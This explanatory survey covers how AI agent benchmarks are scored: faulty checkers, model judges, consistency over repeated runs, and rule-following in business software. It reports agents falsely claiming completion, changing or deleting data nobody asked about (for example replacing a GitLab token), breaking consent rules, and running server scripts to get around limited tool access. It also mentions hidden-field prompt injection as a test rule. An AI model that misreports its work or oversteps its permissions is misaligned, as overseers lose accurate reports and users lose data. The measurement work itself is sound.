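| **All** | **150** | **16 (10.7%)** | **7 (4.7%)** | **5 (3.3%)** | **15.3%** |

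In WebArena, the checker failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. One OSWorld task involved the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, but the rate also depends on who does the labelling. On the 104 runs that all four labelled, Claude Sonnet found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one of the human groups found 20.2%. The two human groups gave the same label to 85.6% of these runs. That sounds high, but both groups called most of the runs genuine failures, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

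$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 65%. This gives a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of these runs were difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

### Why WorkArena's checkers did well

WorkArena's instructions are explicit enough that the database record should end up the same whichever route the agent takes, and the wording of the agent's reply usually doesn't matter. In WebArena, by contrast, a question's answer can be phrased in many acceptable ways, and OSWorld's file tasks often have several acceptable results. If a user asks for double spacing in two paragraphs, for example, the blank line between them can be double-spaced or not. WorkArena's advantage therefore probably comes as much from its explicit goals as from its use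 of a database.

The samples are small, however. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24, but its true rate could still be as high as 14%. The interval is 10% to 42% for WebArena and 10% to 29% for OSWorld, so there is no evidence that either is worse than the other. WorkArena's rate is probably lower than WebArena's, because a split this favourable to WorkArena would occur only about 2% of the time if the two rates were the same.

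Lù and colleagues had experts judge the same collection of runs, and their percentages imply that the experts counted 3 of WorkArena's 30 rejected runs as successes. The two teams probably judged some of these runs differently.

### Correcting a score

An audit like this makes it possible to estimate what a score would have been with a better checker. Suppose an agent has a reported score of 60% on 100 tasks. At OSWorld's rates, the checker wrongly rejected 14% of the 40 failures, or 5.6 tasks, and another 3.5%, or 1.4 tasks, were broken. The 5.6 tasks count as successes and the 1.4 drop out of the total:

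$$\frac{60 + 5.6}{100 - 1.4} \approx 66.5\%$$

The same rates would raise a score of 20% to about 32% but a score of 90% to only about 92%, because the stronger agent has fewer failures to correct. This probably underestimates the correction for very strong agents. As agents improve, they have fewer genuine failures but the faulty checkers remain, so wrong verdicts make up a growing share of recorded failures. If the checkers for 5 tasks in 100 reject every correct solution, a perfect agent scores 95% and all its recorded failures are wrong verdicts.

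The calculation also assumes that all 60 successes were real. If 10% of them weren't, the corrected score would be 60.4%, almost exactly the reported one.

### Runs that passed but shouldn't have

Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't show how often checkers accept bad work. That rate can be estimated from Lù and colleagues' collection, in which six web-agent researchers judged both accepted and rejected runs. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages for 1,106 runs.

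| Benchmark | Accepted by the checker | Wrongly accepted | Rejected by the checker | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 34 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| WorkArena++, level 2 | 24 | 4 | 324 | 32 |
| WebArena | 81 | 17 | 229 | 55 |
| VisualWebArena | 54 | 8 | 222 | 33 |
| AssistantBench | 4 | 3 | 104 | 7 |
| **All** | **197** | **32** | **909** | **130** |

The experts judged that 16% of the accepted runs and 14% of the rejected ones had the wrong verdict. Because the checkers rejected far more runs than they accepted, these errors lowered the overall score, which was 17.8% according to the checkers and 26.7% according to the experts.

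In WorkArena++, experts judged that 10% of the runs the checkers marked as failures had succeeded, the same share as in WorkArena. But so few runs passed that these 32 wrong rejections outnumbered all the acceptances. The experts judged 14.9% of runs successful, while the checkers passed 6.9%. Scores near zero on level 2 may therefore have understated what the early agents could do.

The experts could also have been too generous. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 of the runs that these experts had called successful and counted 8 as failures under their own stricter rules. If the same share held for all the runs the experts had passed, the success rate based on the experts' judgments would fall from 26.7% to about 20%, not far above the checkers' score. This is a rough estimate from 30 runs, but it suggests that the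 checkers' and experts' verdicts differ partly because they use different standards for what counts as finished.

Wrong verdicts can also change rankings. WebArena's checkers scored the open model Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, 29.5% to 25.6%, but the experts scored GPT-4o higher, 42.3% to 33.3%.

The problem remains with newer models. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 WebArena tasks and found between 9 and 14 wrong rejections in each of four set-ups. In one comparison, the checker accepted 49 runs when the agent had 15 steps and 43 when it had 25, which made extra steps look harmful. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues didn't review the runs that had passed, so these corrected scores may be too high.

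### How well model judges agree with people

Having people check every run is expensive. For *OSReward* (2026), a collection of labelled runs, three people judged each run, which took about 800 hours in total. Model judges are much cheaper, and they can assess work that has no checking script.

Early model judges accepted too many failed runs. Lù and colleagues tested twelve, and at least 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures. The judges tended to accept the agent's claims. In one WorkArena++ run, the agent tried several times to apply a filter, failed, and wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, but the agent only added it to the cart. The judge treated this as a purchase.

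Rosset and colleagues tested the judges of two web benchmarks on 140 runs labelled by their own experts. WebVoyager's judge accepted 45% of the failed runs and WebJudge accepted 22%. With a newer model, WebVoyager's judge accepted only 10% of the failed runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones, up from 24%. The design of the judge therefore matters as well as the model.

Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes its criteria before it sees the run, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, which avoids overloading the model or missing a decisive moment in the middle of a long run. It wrongly accepted 1% of the failed runs in the same set and 8% in a second set of 106 runs. On that second set, it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.58, against 0.53 to 0.57 between people).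 But it also rejected almost a third of the good runs.

The choice of judge can change a score by about 20 points. A GPT-5 agent scored 90.6% on WebVoyager according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. Because both judges make errors, the true figure is probably in between.

A screenshot can show edited text without showing whether the agent saved it, and a better judge can't recover that missing information. A script may check a file that doesn't settle the question. The judge in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gathers its own evidence after the run by reading files and databases as well as the screen. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of the runs that the official checkers had failed, compared with 27.9% for a judge that made one pass over the record of the run. Some of those acceptances were probably correct, since Dong and colleagues audited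 runs that OSWorld's checkers had failed and found that 14% had been wrongly rejected.

Recent model judges agree with people much more closely when they decide narrow questions. GPT-5.5 matched human decisions on rubric criteria 96% of the time in *SkillForgeBench* (2026), and a judge of phone agents reached 95.7% in *iPrefBench* (2026). In *iOSWorld* (2026), however, larger judges agreed with people no better than smaller ones, and GPT-5.4 systematically rejected good runs. Anyone who uses a model judge therefore needs to test it against human labels on the same kind of task.

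Developers also have a conflict of interest when they change the checker used to score their own agent. In evaluating its own agent, *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 WebArena tasks and replaced the string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The reasons were sensible, but the resulting score can't be compared with scores from the original checkers.

### Repaired benchmarks

*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checkers that didn't match the instructions. The new checkers specify the expected type of answer, so they can ignore differences in formatting, and they read the site's stored data when a task changes something. The agent must also reply in a fixed format. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the reply includes the kind of operation performed and a status code, such as "permission denied",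 whereas the original accepted a general "N/A" for any impossible task.

These changes reduced wrong rejections by about 11% for the one agent the developers tested. If that is a relative reduction, most wrong rejections remain. The new version also misses some successes because some checkers look for a particular request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can create the required forum post through the site's programming interface, which those checkers don't recognise.

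For OSWorld-Verified, about ten people spent roughly two months fixing problems that users had reported. XLANG Lab had already spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release. The team allowed for small differences in colour and layout, accepted more than one correct solution, and moved some tasks to websites that don't block programs. The audit by Dong and colleagues used this repaired version for its OSWorld runs, and 17.5% of the failure verdicts on those runs were still wrong. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks in the repaired version, including a wrong reference answer to a price calculation.

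### Drift and leaked answers

Some tasks stop working after their release. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data from the internet, according to Epoch AI. The checker for one hotel search looks for evidence at an exact position in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Another task relied on an export button that a speed-testing website later removed.

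Repairs also make scores harder to compare over time. XLANG Lab tried to change the checkers and leave the instructions alone, but Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release altered most instructions and that the maintainers had since changed about another 10%. Some of the rise in OSWorld scores may therefore come from easier or clearer tasks.

Public tasks can end up in training data, and an agent with internet access may find their solutions during a run. OSWorld's task files are on Hugging Face, where one entry lists the checking function and the three image files it will compare. XLANG Lab keeps the reference files there as well. Epoch AI points out that an agent could download the expected result, often a single file, and the checker would accept it. Epoch AI knew of no case of this when it wrote its review.

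If the software runs on the testers' own machines, they can stop agents from searching for answers by blocking all other addresses. They can't do this when searching the web is part of the task, so Dong and colleagues recommend dating the questions and logging every source the agent opens. A company testing an agent on its own systems has a similar problem, because the answers may be in the documents the agent is allowed to search, and the logs of one test may end up in the training data for the next model.

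## Consistency over repeated runs and unnoticed errors

Even when a benchmark grades a run correctly, the grade applies only to that run. Most benchmarks run each task once, or run it a few times and report the average, and neither figure shows whether the agent will succeed the next time it gets the same task.

Suppose two agents both have a success rate of 80%. Agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the others. Agent B has an 80% chance on every task. If a company gives both agents every task eight times, agent A succeeds all eight times on 80% of the tasks. Agent B does so on only

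$$0.8^8 \approx 0.168$$

or about 17% of them.

Suppose agent A fails the same fifth of its jobs every time, while agent B's failures change from week to week. A company can find A's failing jobs in a trial, give them to its staff and let the agent do the rest. A trial of B wouldn't show which jobs it would fail later, so somebody would have to check everything it did.

### How pass^k works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that distinguishes these agents. The benchmark simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written policy and calls functions that change a database. It succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the right state. The simulated customer words its requests differently each time, so the conversation varies slightly between attempts at the same task.

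The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. Testers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The estimate for one task is then

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ successful runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.6 to pass^2.

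GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if it had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest. The actual figure was in between, so GPT-4o almost always solved some tasks, while its success on others varied from run to run.

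Programmers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This reverses the ranking of the imaginary agents, because agent B's pass@8 is over 99.99% while agent A's is still 80%. The measure makes sense for code that comes with tests, since the user can keep trying until the tests pass. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on programming for enterprise resource planning systems, leaves out pass@k because its users wouldn't keep retrying like this. It runs each task five times and reports the share solved every time. In live business software, a second attempt can also do damage, such as ordering a second laptop.

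High consistency isn't always good, however. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency on each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate on that task. Agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.36, but an agent that fails every task every time also gets 1. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that audit patient records, therefore separates cases where repeated runs agree on the right verdict from cases where they agree on the same wrong one. Comparing answers across runs can't distinguish the two.

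### Repeated runs in 2026

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three agents three times on OSWorld's desktop tasks. Bechard and colleagues instead used ten instances of each type of task on ServiceNow and calculated how often their terminal agent solved all ten. This measure is probably more useful to a company, which orders laptops for different people rather than repeating an identical order.

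The last column of the table shows what the score would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task, as agent B does.

| Source | Agent | Average success | Success every time | If every task had the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, same task three times | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |
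| Bechard and colleagues, ten instances of each type | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 79% | about 41% | 10% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 74% | about 9% | 5% |

On OSWorld, the agents look more like agent A than agent B, although their results on a large minority of tasks still vary from run to run. In a longer experiment with GPT-5, the agent solved about 36% of the tasks in all ten runs and about 78% in at least one, which leaves roughly 42% that it solved in some runs and failed in others.

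The ServiceNow result is more worrying for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average is about five points below that of Opus 4.6, but it completed all ten instances of only about 9% of task types, compared with 41% for Opus. Opus's failures were concentrated in certain task types, which a company could reserve for people, while Sonnet's were spread over nearly all types. The exact percentages matter less than the difference between the models, because ten out of ten is a strict test and one faulty checker is enough to fail a whole type.

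Other 2026 tests found similar or larger variation:

- *ORAgentBench* (2026) gives agents problems from operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like schedules and deliveries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 of them every time. On the hard tasks, it solved 11 of 34 at least once and one every time.
- In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of individual interface components, GPT-5 mini passed exactly 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. But 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time, with as many changing from pass to fail as from fail to pass.
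- *SaaS-Bench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on a workflow for handling an employee's grievance. One run earned 19 of 28 points and another earned none. In workflows this long, a choice made early can block much of what follows.

Both a single score and an average hide all of this. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) points out that EnterpriseOps-Gym, Malay and colleagues' test on rebuilt business systems, runs each task three times only to make its average more precise. The paper argues that an audit that runs each task once will miss harm that agents do only on some runs.

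### Why the same task goes differently

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, which may make an agent's results vary between runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three small open models, two became more consistent, but the share of tasks that the third solved in all three runs fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Small changes in the environment also mattered. When the researchers changed only the look of the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for succeeding every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

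Vague instructions were a larger cause. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to state exactly what counted as success, GPT-5 solved 57.6% of the tasks every time, up from 45.4%, and Claude rose to 67.3%. Some of this gain doesn't reflect better work, because the researchers took the missing details from the checkers. An agent that chooses sensibly between two readings of an instruction will look unreliable if the checker accepts only one.

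Finally, agents choose different methods on different runs, and some methods are more fragile than others. The researchers had a model compare earlier runs of a task and write a plan for the next ones. Two rounds of this raised GPT-5's score from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude's score ended slightly lower than it began. The researchers suspect this was because Claude tends to write code, and the model comparing the runs couldn't easily detect what the code had changed.

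### Where failed runs go wrong

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails but not at what point in the run. Dong and colleagues took the 122 runs that their audit of failure verdicts had confirmed as genuine failures and classified each by the earliest mistake that made it fail.

| First decisive mistake | Runs | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | 20 kept retrying a plan without finding an alternative, 18 went against the instructions, 5 relied on a feature that doesn't exist |
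| Execution | 17 | 13.9% | 9 chose the wrong position or control, 6 used a tool wrongly or needed an action they didn't have, 2 lost information from earlier steps |
| Checking their own work | 48 | 39.3% | 36 repeated an action that had no effect, 8 stopped too early, 4 missed a check or got it wrong |
| Something else | 6 | 4.9% | |
| Unclear | 8 | 6.6% | |

Of the 122 runs, 23 came from WorkArena, but Dong and colleagues give the diagnosis only for the five benchmarks combined. In their one WorkArena example, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

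The small share of execution mistakes supports the view of Boisvert and colleagues that agents in 2024 failed mostly at planning and reasoning. But the categories are hard to separate. The two models that labelled the runs agreed only moderately on why a run had failed (a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.71 on whether it had failed). An agent that keeps clicking an unresponsive button may have a bad plan, have picked the wrong button or not have noticed that nothing happened.

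If both kinds of repetition are counted, 56 of the 122 agents were stuck in loops. This failure is easy to catch. Dong and colleagues suggest a program that looks for repeated actions on an unchanged screen, which would take almost no compute. They haven't tested it, and slow pages could trigger it by mistake.

However, 75 of these 122 runs came from GPT-4o and other models of its time, and stronger agents get stuck less often.

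### Subgoals: OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked newer agents' progress through 305 desktop tasks by dividing them into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. Later subgoals depend on earlier ones, so an agent that fails the first can't skip to the second.

People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded runs. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether the subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge against these labels. Its judgments of whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the labels 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at judging whether a step made progress or whether a subgoal was possible.

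The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The tasks are also harder and use an average of 3.45 programs instead of 1.34, so the gap doesn't show that scoring by subgoal is stricter. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, but six models scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, too close to rank on 305 tasks.

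Opus 5 completed 85.6% of feasible subgoals and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1%, although Sol finished slightly fewer whole tasks (74.8%). If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, Opus 5 missed about 59% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed and Sol missed about 27%. In those tasks, Opus 5 tended to go wrong early or badly, while Sol usually completed most of the subgoals. A person finishing a failed task would rather take over from Sol, provided they could tell which part was missing.

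Agents also differ in how long they persist with something that won't work. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on infeasible subgoals, compared with 17.8 for Sol and 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are probably less reliable than the main scores because the judge is weak at assessing feasibility. Successful runs can also include wasted steps. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

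### Office work with almost no visible mistakes

The best agents of late 2026 rarely make the kinds of mistakes listed in Dong and colleagues' table, at least on ordinary office work. In the December study by Artificial Analysis, agents follow a short brief to edit files in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They work only from screenshots and can earn partial credit. Most of the 52 tasks allow 120 turns, and all the main tasks have a two-hour limit.

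GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. These four models lost most of their points on two tasks in which the agent must follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra scored at least 99.5%. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on those 50, so it must have earned about half the points on the two line-following tasks. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but found no fair ones that separated the top models.

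Five of the models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. In the seven models whose errors Artificial Analysis examined, misread values caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. An agent might read a 3 as an 8 and then enter the 8 correctly. Its actions would then show no sign of the mistake, unlike those of the agent that clicked 27 times.

The agents' own reports usually don't warn the person who receives the spreadsheet about errors either. In 349 (87%) of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The instructions told the agent to finish when it believed the work was complete, so most of these agents were presumably mistaken rather than deceptive.

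Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks repeatedly and concluded that retries don't help much. For four models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. The rest, roughly half or more, were on items that it got right at least once. Running the task again wouldn't by itself fix these, because nobody would know which version to keep. Comparing two versions and checking the values that differ might catch many of them, but it would mean paying for the work twice.

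Code tools avoid much of the problem. Agents that got the same files and briefs but ran code instead of using a browser scored 2 to 3 points higher, presumably because they could read the values directly from the file. The cost per attempt also fell, from $0.17 to $0.087 for GPT-6.1 Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Claude Opus 5.5. On a separate set of 25 longer banking tasks, code tools were about 80% cheaper for Terra and 90% cheaper for GPT-6 Luna. These savings are similar to those of Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents, and they also depend on the agent having access to the files.

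### False reports of completion

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured the rate of "false success", in which an agent claims a success that the database contradicts. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card when there is no record of a refund.

The main evidence is 9,876 runs by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim, 753 ended with the agent admitting that it couldn't finish, and 361 were ambiguous. False claims were about 6% of all runs. A program sorted the runs by the wording of the agent's last message, and people who checked 200 of them agreed with it 91.5% of the time.

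Agents made false claims in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on shop tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check their own device and tell the agent that the problem remains. Advani sees this as a promising sign for independent checks, but with only one such setting he can't rule out other explanations.

A second set of runs came from AppWorld, where coding agents handle email, payments and shopping, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. In 75.8% of the failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". This figure excludes agents that always recorded success, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are old.

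Model developers know about the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scores false claims of completion in the system cards published with its Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges in the cards that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours in coding work. The same paper cites Tang and colleagues, who found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes in 20,574 coding sessions.

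Advani tested whether another model could catch false claims of success by reading the record of each run. He tried five model judges with several kinds of instructions and measured the chance that a judge would find a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, where 50% is guessing. No judge got above 65% on the customer service runs, even with the full description of the task. Like the judges that Lù and colleagues tested, they tended to trust the agent's own account. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen in training, but it needs labelled failures from the same kind of work. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

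### How much work people still have to check

If an agent's claim of success isn't enough, a company has to decide which results people should review. Much less review is needed when the agent's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much review 16 agent systems would need on 750 cases from *CliniCARE-Bench*. The agent answers a question about a patient's record, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and reports its confidence. A rule then determines which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

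The researchers looked for the rule that would bring the combined accuracy of agent and clinician to a target with the fewest clinician reviews, then tested it on cases they had held back. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 therefore needed 96 more reviews per thousand cases despite its slightly higher score, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

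Some of the review was needed for statistical certainty, because accuracy on the held-back cases had to exceed the target by enough to support it. The 76% target is also low, since almost a quarter of the final answers could still be wrong after clinicians had reviewed about a third of the cases.

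## Company rules, permissions and unrequested changes

Someone who reviews an agent's finished work can miss what the agent did along the way. Suppose a support ticket reports that a customer's invoices go to an old address because the customer has two records. The agent deletes the older record, confirms that the address is now correct and closes the ticket. A checker that tests only for a closed ticket and a correct address passes this run. But the deleted record held three years of orders, and the company forbids deleting customer records without a manager's approval.

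Success under rules means the agent completed the task without breaking any policy, permission or confidentiality limit. WorkArena and WorkArena++ don't score this.

### Completion under policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), from IBM Research, has 375 tasks in the code-hosting site GitLab, the administration pages of an online shop and SuiteCRM, an open-source system for customer records. The tasks include 3,057 rules for the agent to follow, about eight per task, and the rules are of six kinds.

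| Kind of rule | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 322 | Ask the user before deleting a customer record |
| Boundaries | 1,120 | A sales assistant may not open financial reports |
| Strict execution | 959 | Don't invent a bank account when filing expenses |
| Order of authority | 152 | Keep a new code repository private even if the user wants it public |
| Security | 386 | Ignore instructions that somebody has hidden in a "Job Title" field |
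| Error handling | 118 | Report a maintenance pop-up and stop |

The organisation's rules take precedence over the user's preferences, which take precedence over the task's instructions. The harness repeats the rules with every observation, so an agent doesn't have to find or remember them.

The main measure is completion under policy (CuP). Let $C_t$ be 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 if it didn't, and let $V_d^t$ be the number of times it broke a rule of kind $d$. Over $T$ tasks,

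$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_d V_d^t = 0\Big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the agent broke no rules and 0 otherwise, so a single violation removes all credit for the task.

Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available web agents, all running on GPT-4o. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Completed tasks with no violation |
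|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | about 34% | 20% | about 59% |
| WorkArena's older agent | 26% | 15% | about 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | about 80% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | about 62% |

On average, agents broke a rule in almost four in ten of the tasks they completed. These scores are also generous, because an agent got credit if any of three attempts succeeded. Agents completed only 2% to 5% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts.

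WebVoyager seldom reached the pages where the rules applied. Levy and colleagues attribute its small gap to this weakness, so the gap doesn't show that it was the most careful agent. Failure to reach those pages may also explain why agents rarely broke the boundary rules, the largest group of rules. About 70% of the violations involved consent or strict execution, which come up early in a task. AgentWorkflowMemory, which learns from its earlier runs, failed to ask for consent 37 times, compared with four for WorkArena's agent. Levy and colleagues suspect that what it learned helped it finish tasks but not stop to ask.

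Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five. Completion ignoring policy was almost the same across the groups, so the tasks with more rules weren't simply harder. The groups probably count kinds of rule, not single rules, because otherwise most tasks would fall in the last group and the overall average couldn't be as high as 15%. Each extra rule gives the agent another chance to fail, as each extra step does in a long task. Real companies have far more than five rules, although most of them don't apply to any one job.

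### Newer models on customer records

All of those agents ran on a 2024 model. In a more recent Salesforce test, CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 of the 555 tasks include at least one explicit prohibition. Banerjee and colleagues check whether the agent calls a forbidden function, changes a protected record, or uses another customer's identifiers in a call. The third check covers part of what companies mean by confidentiality, since an agent that never looks up the wrong customer can't reveal that customer's details. A forbidden call counts against the agent even if the system refuses it.

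The sixteen systems made 2,640 runs on these tasks. They obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of the runs, but met all of a task's requirements in only 66.8%. On the 390 tasks without prohibitions, they succeeded in 82.1% of runs.

Most of the 15-point difference is not due to broken rules. Of the 876 failed runs on tasks with prohibitions, 644 broke none of them. In those runs, the agent did the permitted part of the job wrongly or not at all. For example, it might correctly refuse to move a booking to an ineligible flight but never offer the eligible one. Tasks with prohibitions may also be harder in other ways.

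The 91.2% is hard to interpret for the same reason as WebVoyager's small gap. Banerjee and colleagues note that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it recognised the rule, got stuck, or never had access to the function. They cite a 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, which warns that such tests can fail to separate safety from general ability.

The 8.8% of runs that broke a prohibition can't be compared with the 38% of completed tasks that involved a violation in ST-WebAgentBench. The 8.8% is a share of all runs, while the 38% is a share of successful ones, and ST-WebAgentBench has many more rules per task. It's plausible that newer models follow written rules much better, but these figures don't measure any improvement.

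Other tests for business agents score rule-following differently. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) includes requests that involve confidential data and separately scores whether the agent recognises and refuses them. An agent can do well on the ordinary tasks and still leak data, so a reader has to look at both scores. *SOPBench* (2026) tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures, a company's fixed steps for a job. An agent passes only if its actions were allowed, it made the required checks first and the database ended in the right state. An agent that issues a correct refund without first verifying the customer's identity would therefore fail.

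### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent can also do harm without breaking any written rule, by changing something the task never mentioned. Most checkers can't detect these side effects because they compare only the requested part of the system with the expected result. For example, if the task is to create a problem record, the checker passes the run if it finds a record with the right values, even if the agent also created a duplicate.

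Bechard and colleagues audited their runs on ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext to see how often this happened. They examined every request that could change data in 2,911 runs by terminal agents and 2,914 by tool-use agents. They left out the web agents because a click log doesn't show whether a click submitted a form or opened a menu.

On tasks that only ask for information, any attempt to change data is unrequested. Terminal agents tried to change data on 9 of 465 such tasks and tool-use agents on 2 of 466. In 200 ServiceNow runs that each asked for a single new record, terminal agents created two records in 2 runs and tool-use agents in none. The checker still passed one of the two runs with duplicates.

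These numbers are small, and the difference between the two kinds of agent could be due to chance. But at a rate of about 2%, an agent that looks up a thousand records a week would send about 19 unrequested changes, and nobody would expect any because the job was only to read.

The clearest case was a GitLab task that asked for the user's RSS feed token, a code that lets a news reader fetch private updates. Agents built on three of the four models tried to replace the token instead of reading it. Replacing it would give the user a valid token but would presumably cut off every program using the old one.

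Terminal agents sent 3.30 changes per task overall, compared with 1.23 for tool-use agents. Most of the extra requests were retries, and the platforms refused 31% of them, compared with 2% for the tool-use agents. Retries could plausibly also create duplicates when an agent repeats a request that had already gone through.

The audit covers what the agents sent but not the final state of the system, so it could miss changes that the platform made in response. An unwanted change in these tasks affects only one record, but Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more in systems where one change triggers others.

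A better checker would compare the system before and after the run and reject any change the task didn't call for. Banerjee and colleagues do this only for the records that each task lists as protected. They credit *AppWorld* (which simulates email and payments) and Microsoft's *STATE-Bench* (2026) with protecting unrelated records more broadly. Broad comparisons are harder to write for live business software, which constantly updates its own timestamps and logs.

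### Permissions

Limiting an agent to a fixed list of functions does not always prevent risky actions. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool-use agents had no function for the data they needed, so they used one of their functions to create a script on ServiceNow's server and ran it there. The script had all the privileges of the agent's account. According to Bechard and colleagues, this workaround is harder to audit than the direct request it replaced.

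The researchers conclude that a company should restrict the account's permissions rather than the list of commands. Blocking commands does little, because a single permitted command for sending web requests gives access to the whole API. An account with only the permissions the job needs limits what an agent can do by any route. A read-only account for lookups, for example, would have stopped the agents from replacing the GitLab token. The researchers also suggest keeping login details in a separate program that adds them to outgoing requests, though their own terminal agents could read those details.

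Permissions don't cover every case. The agent in the invoice example may need the right to delete records for other parts of its job, and then only its own judgment or a required approval can prevent a wrong deletion.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

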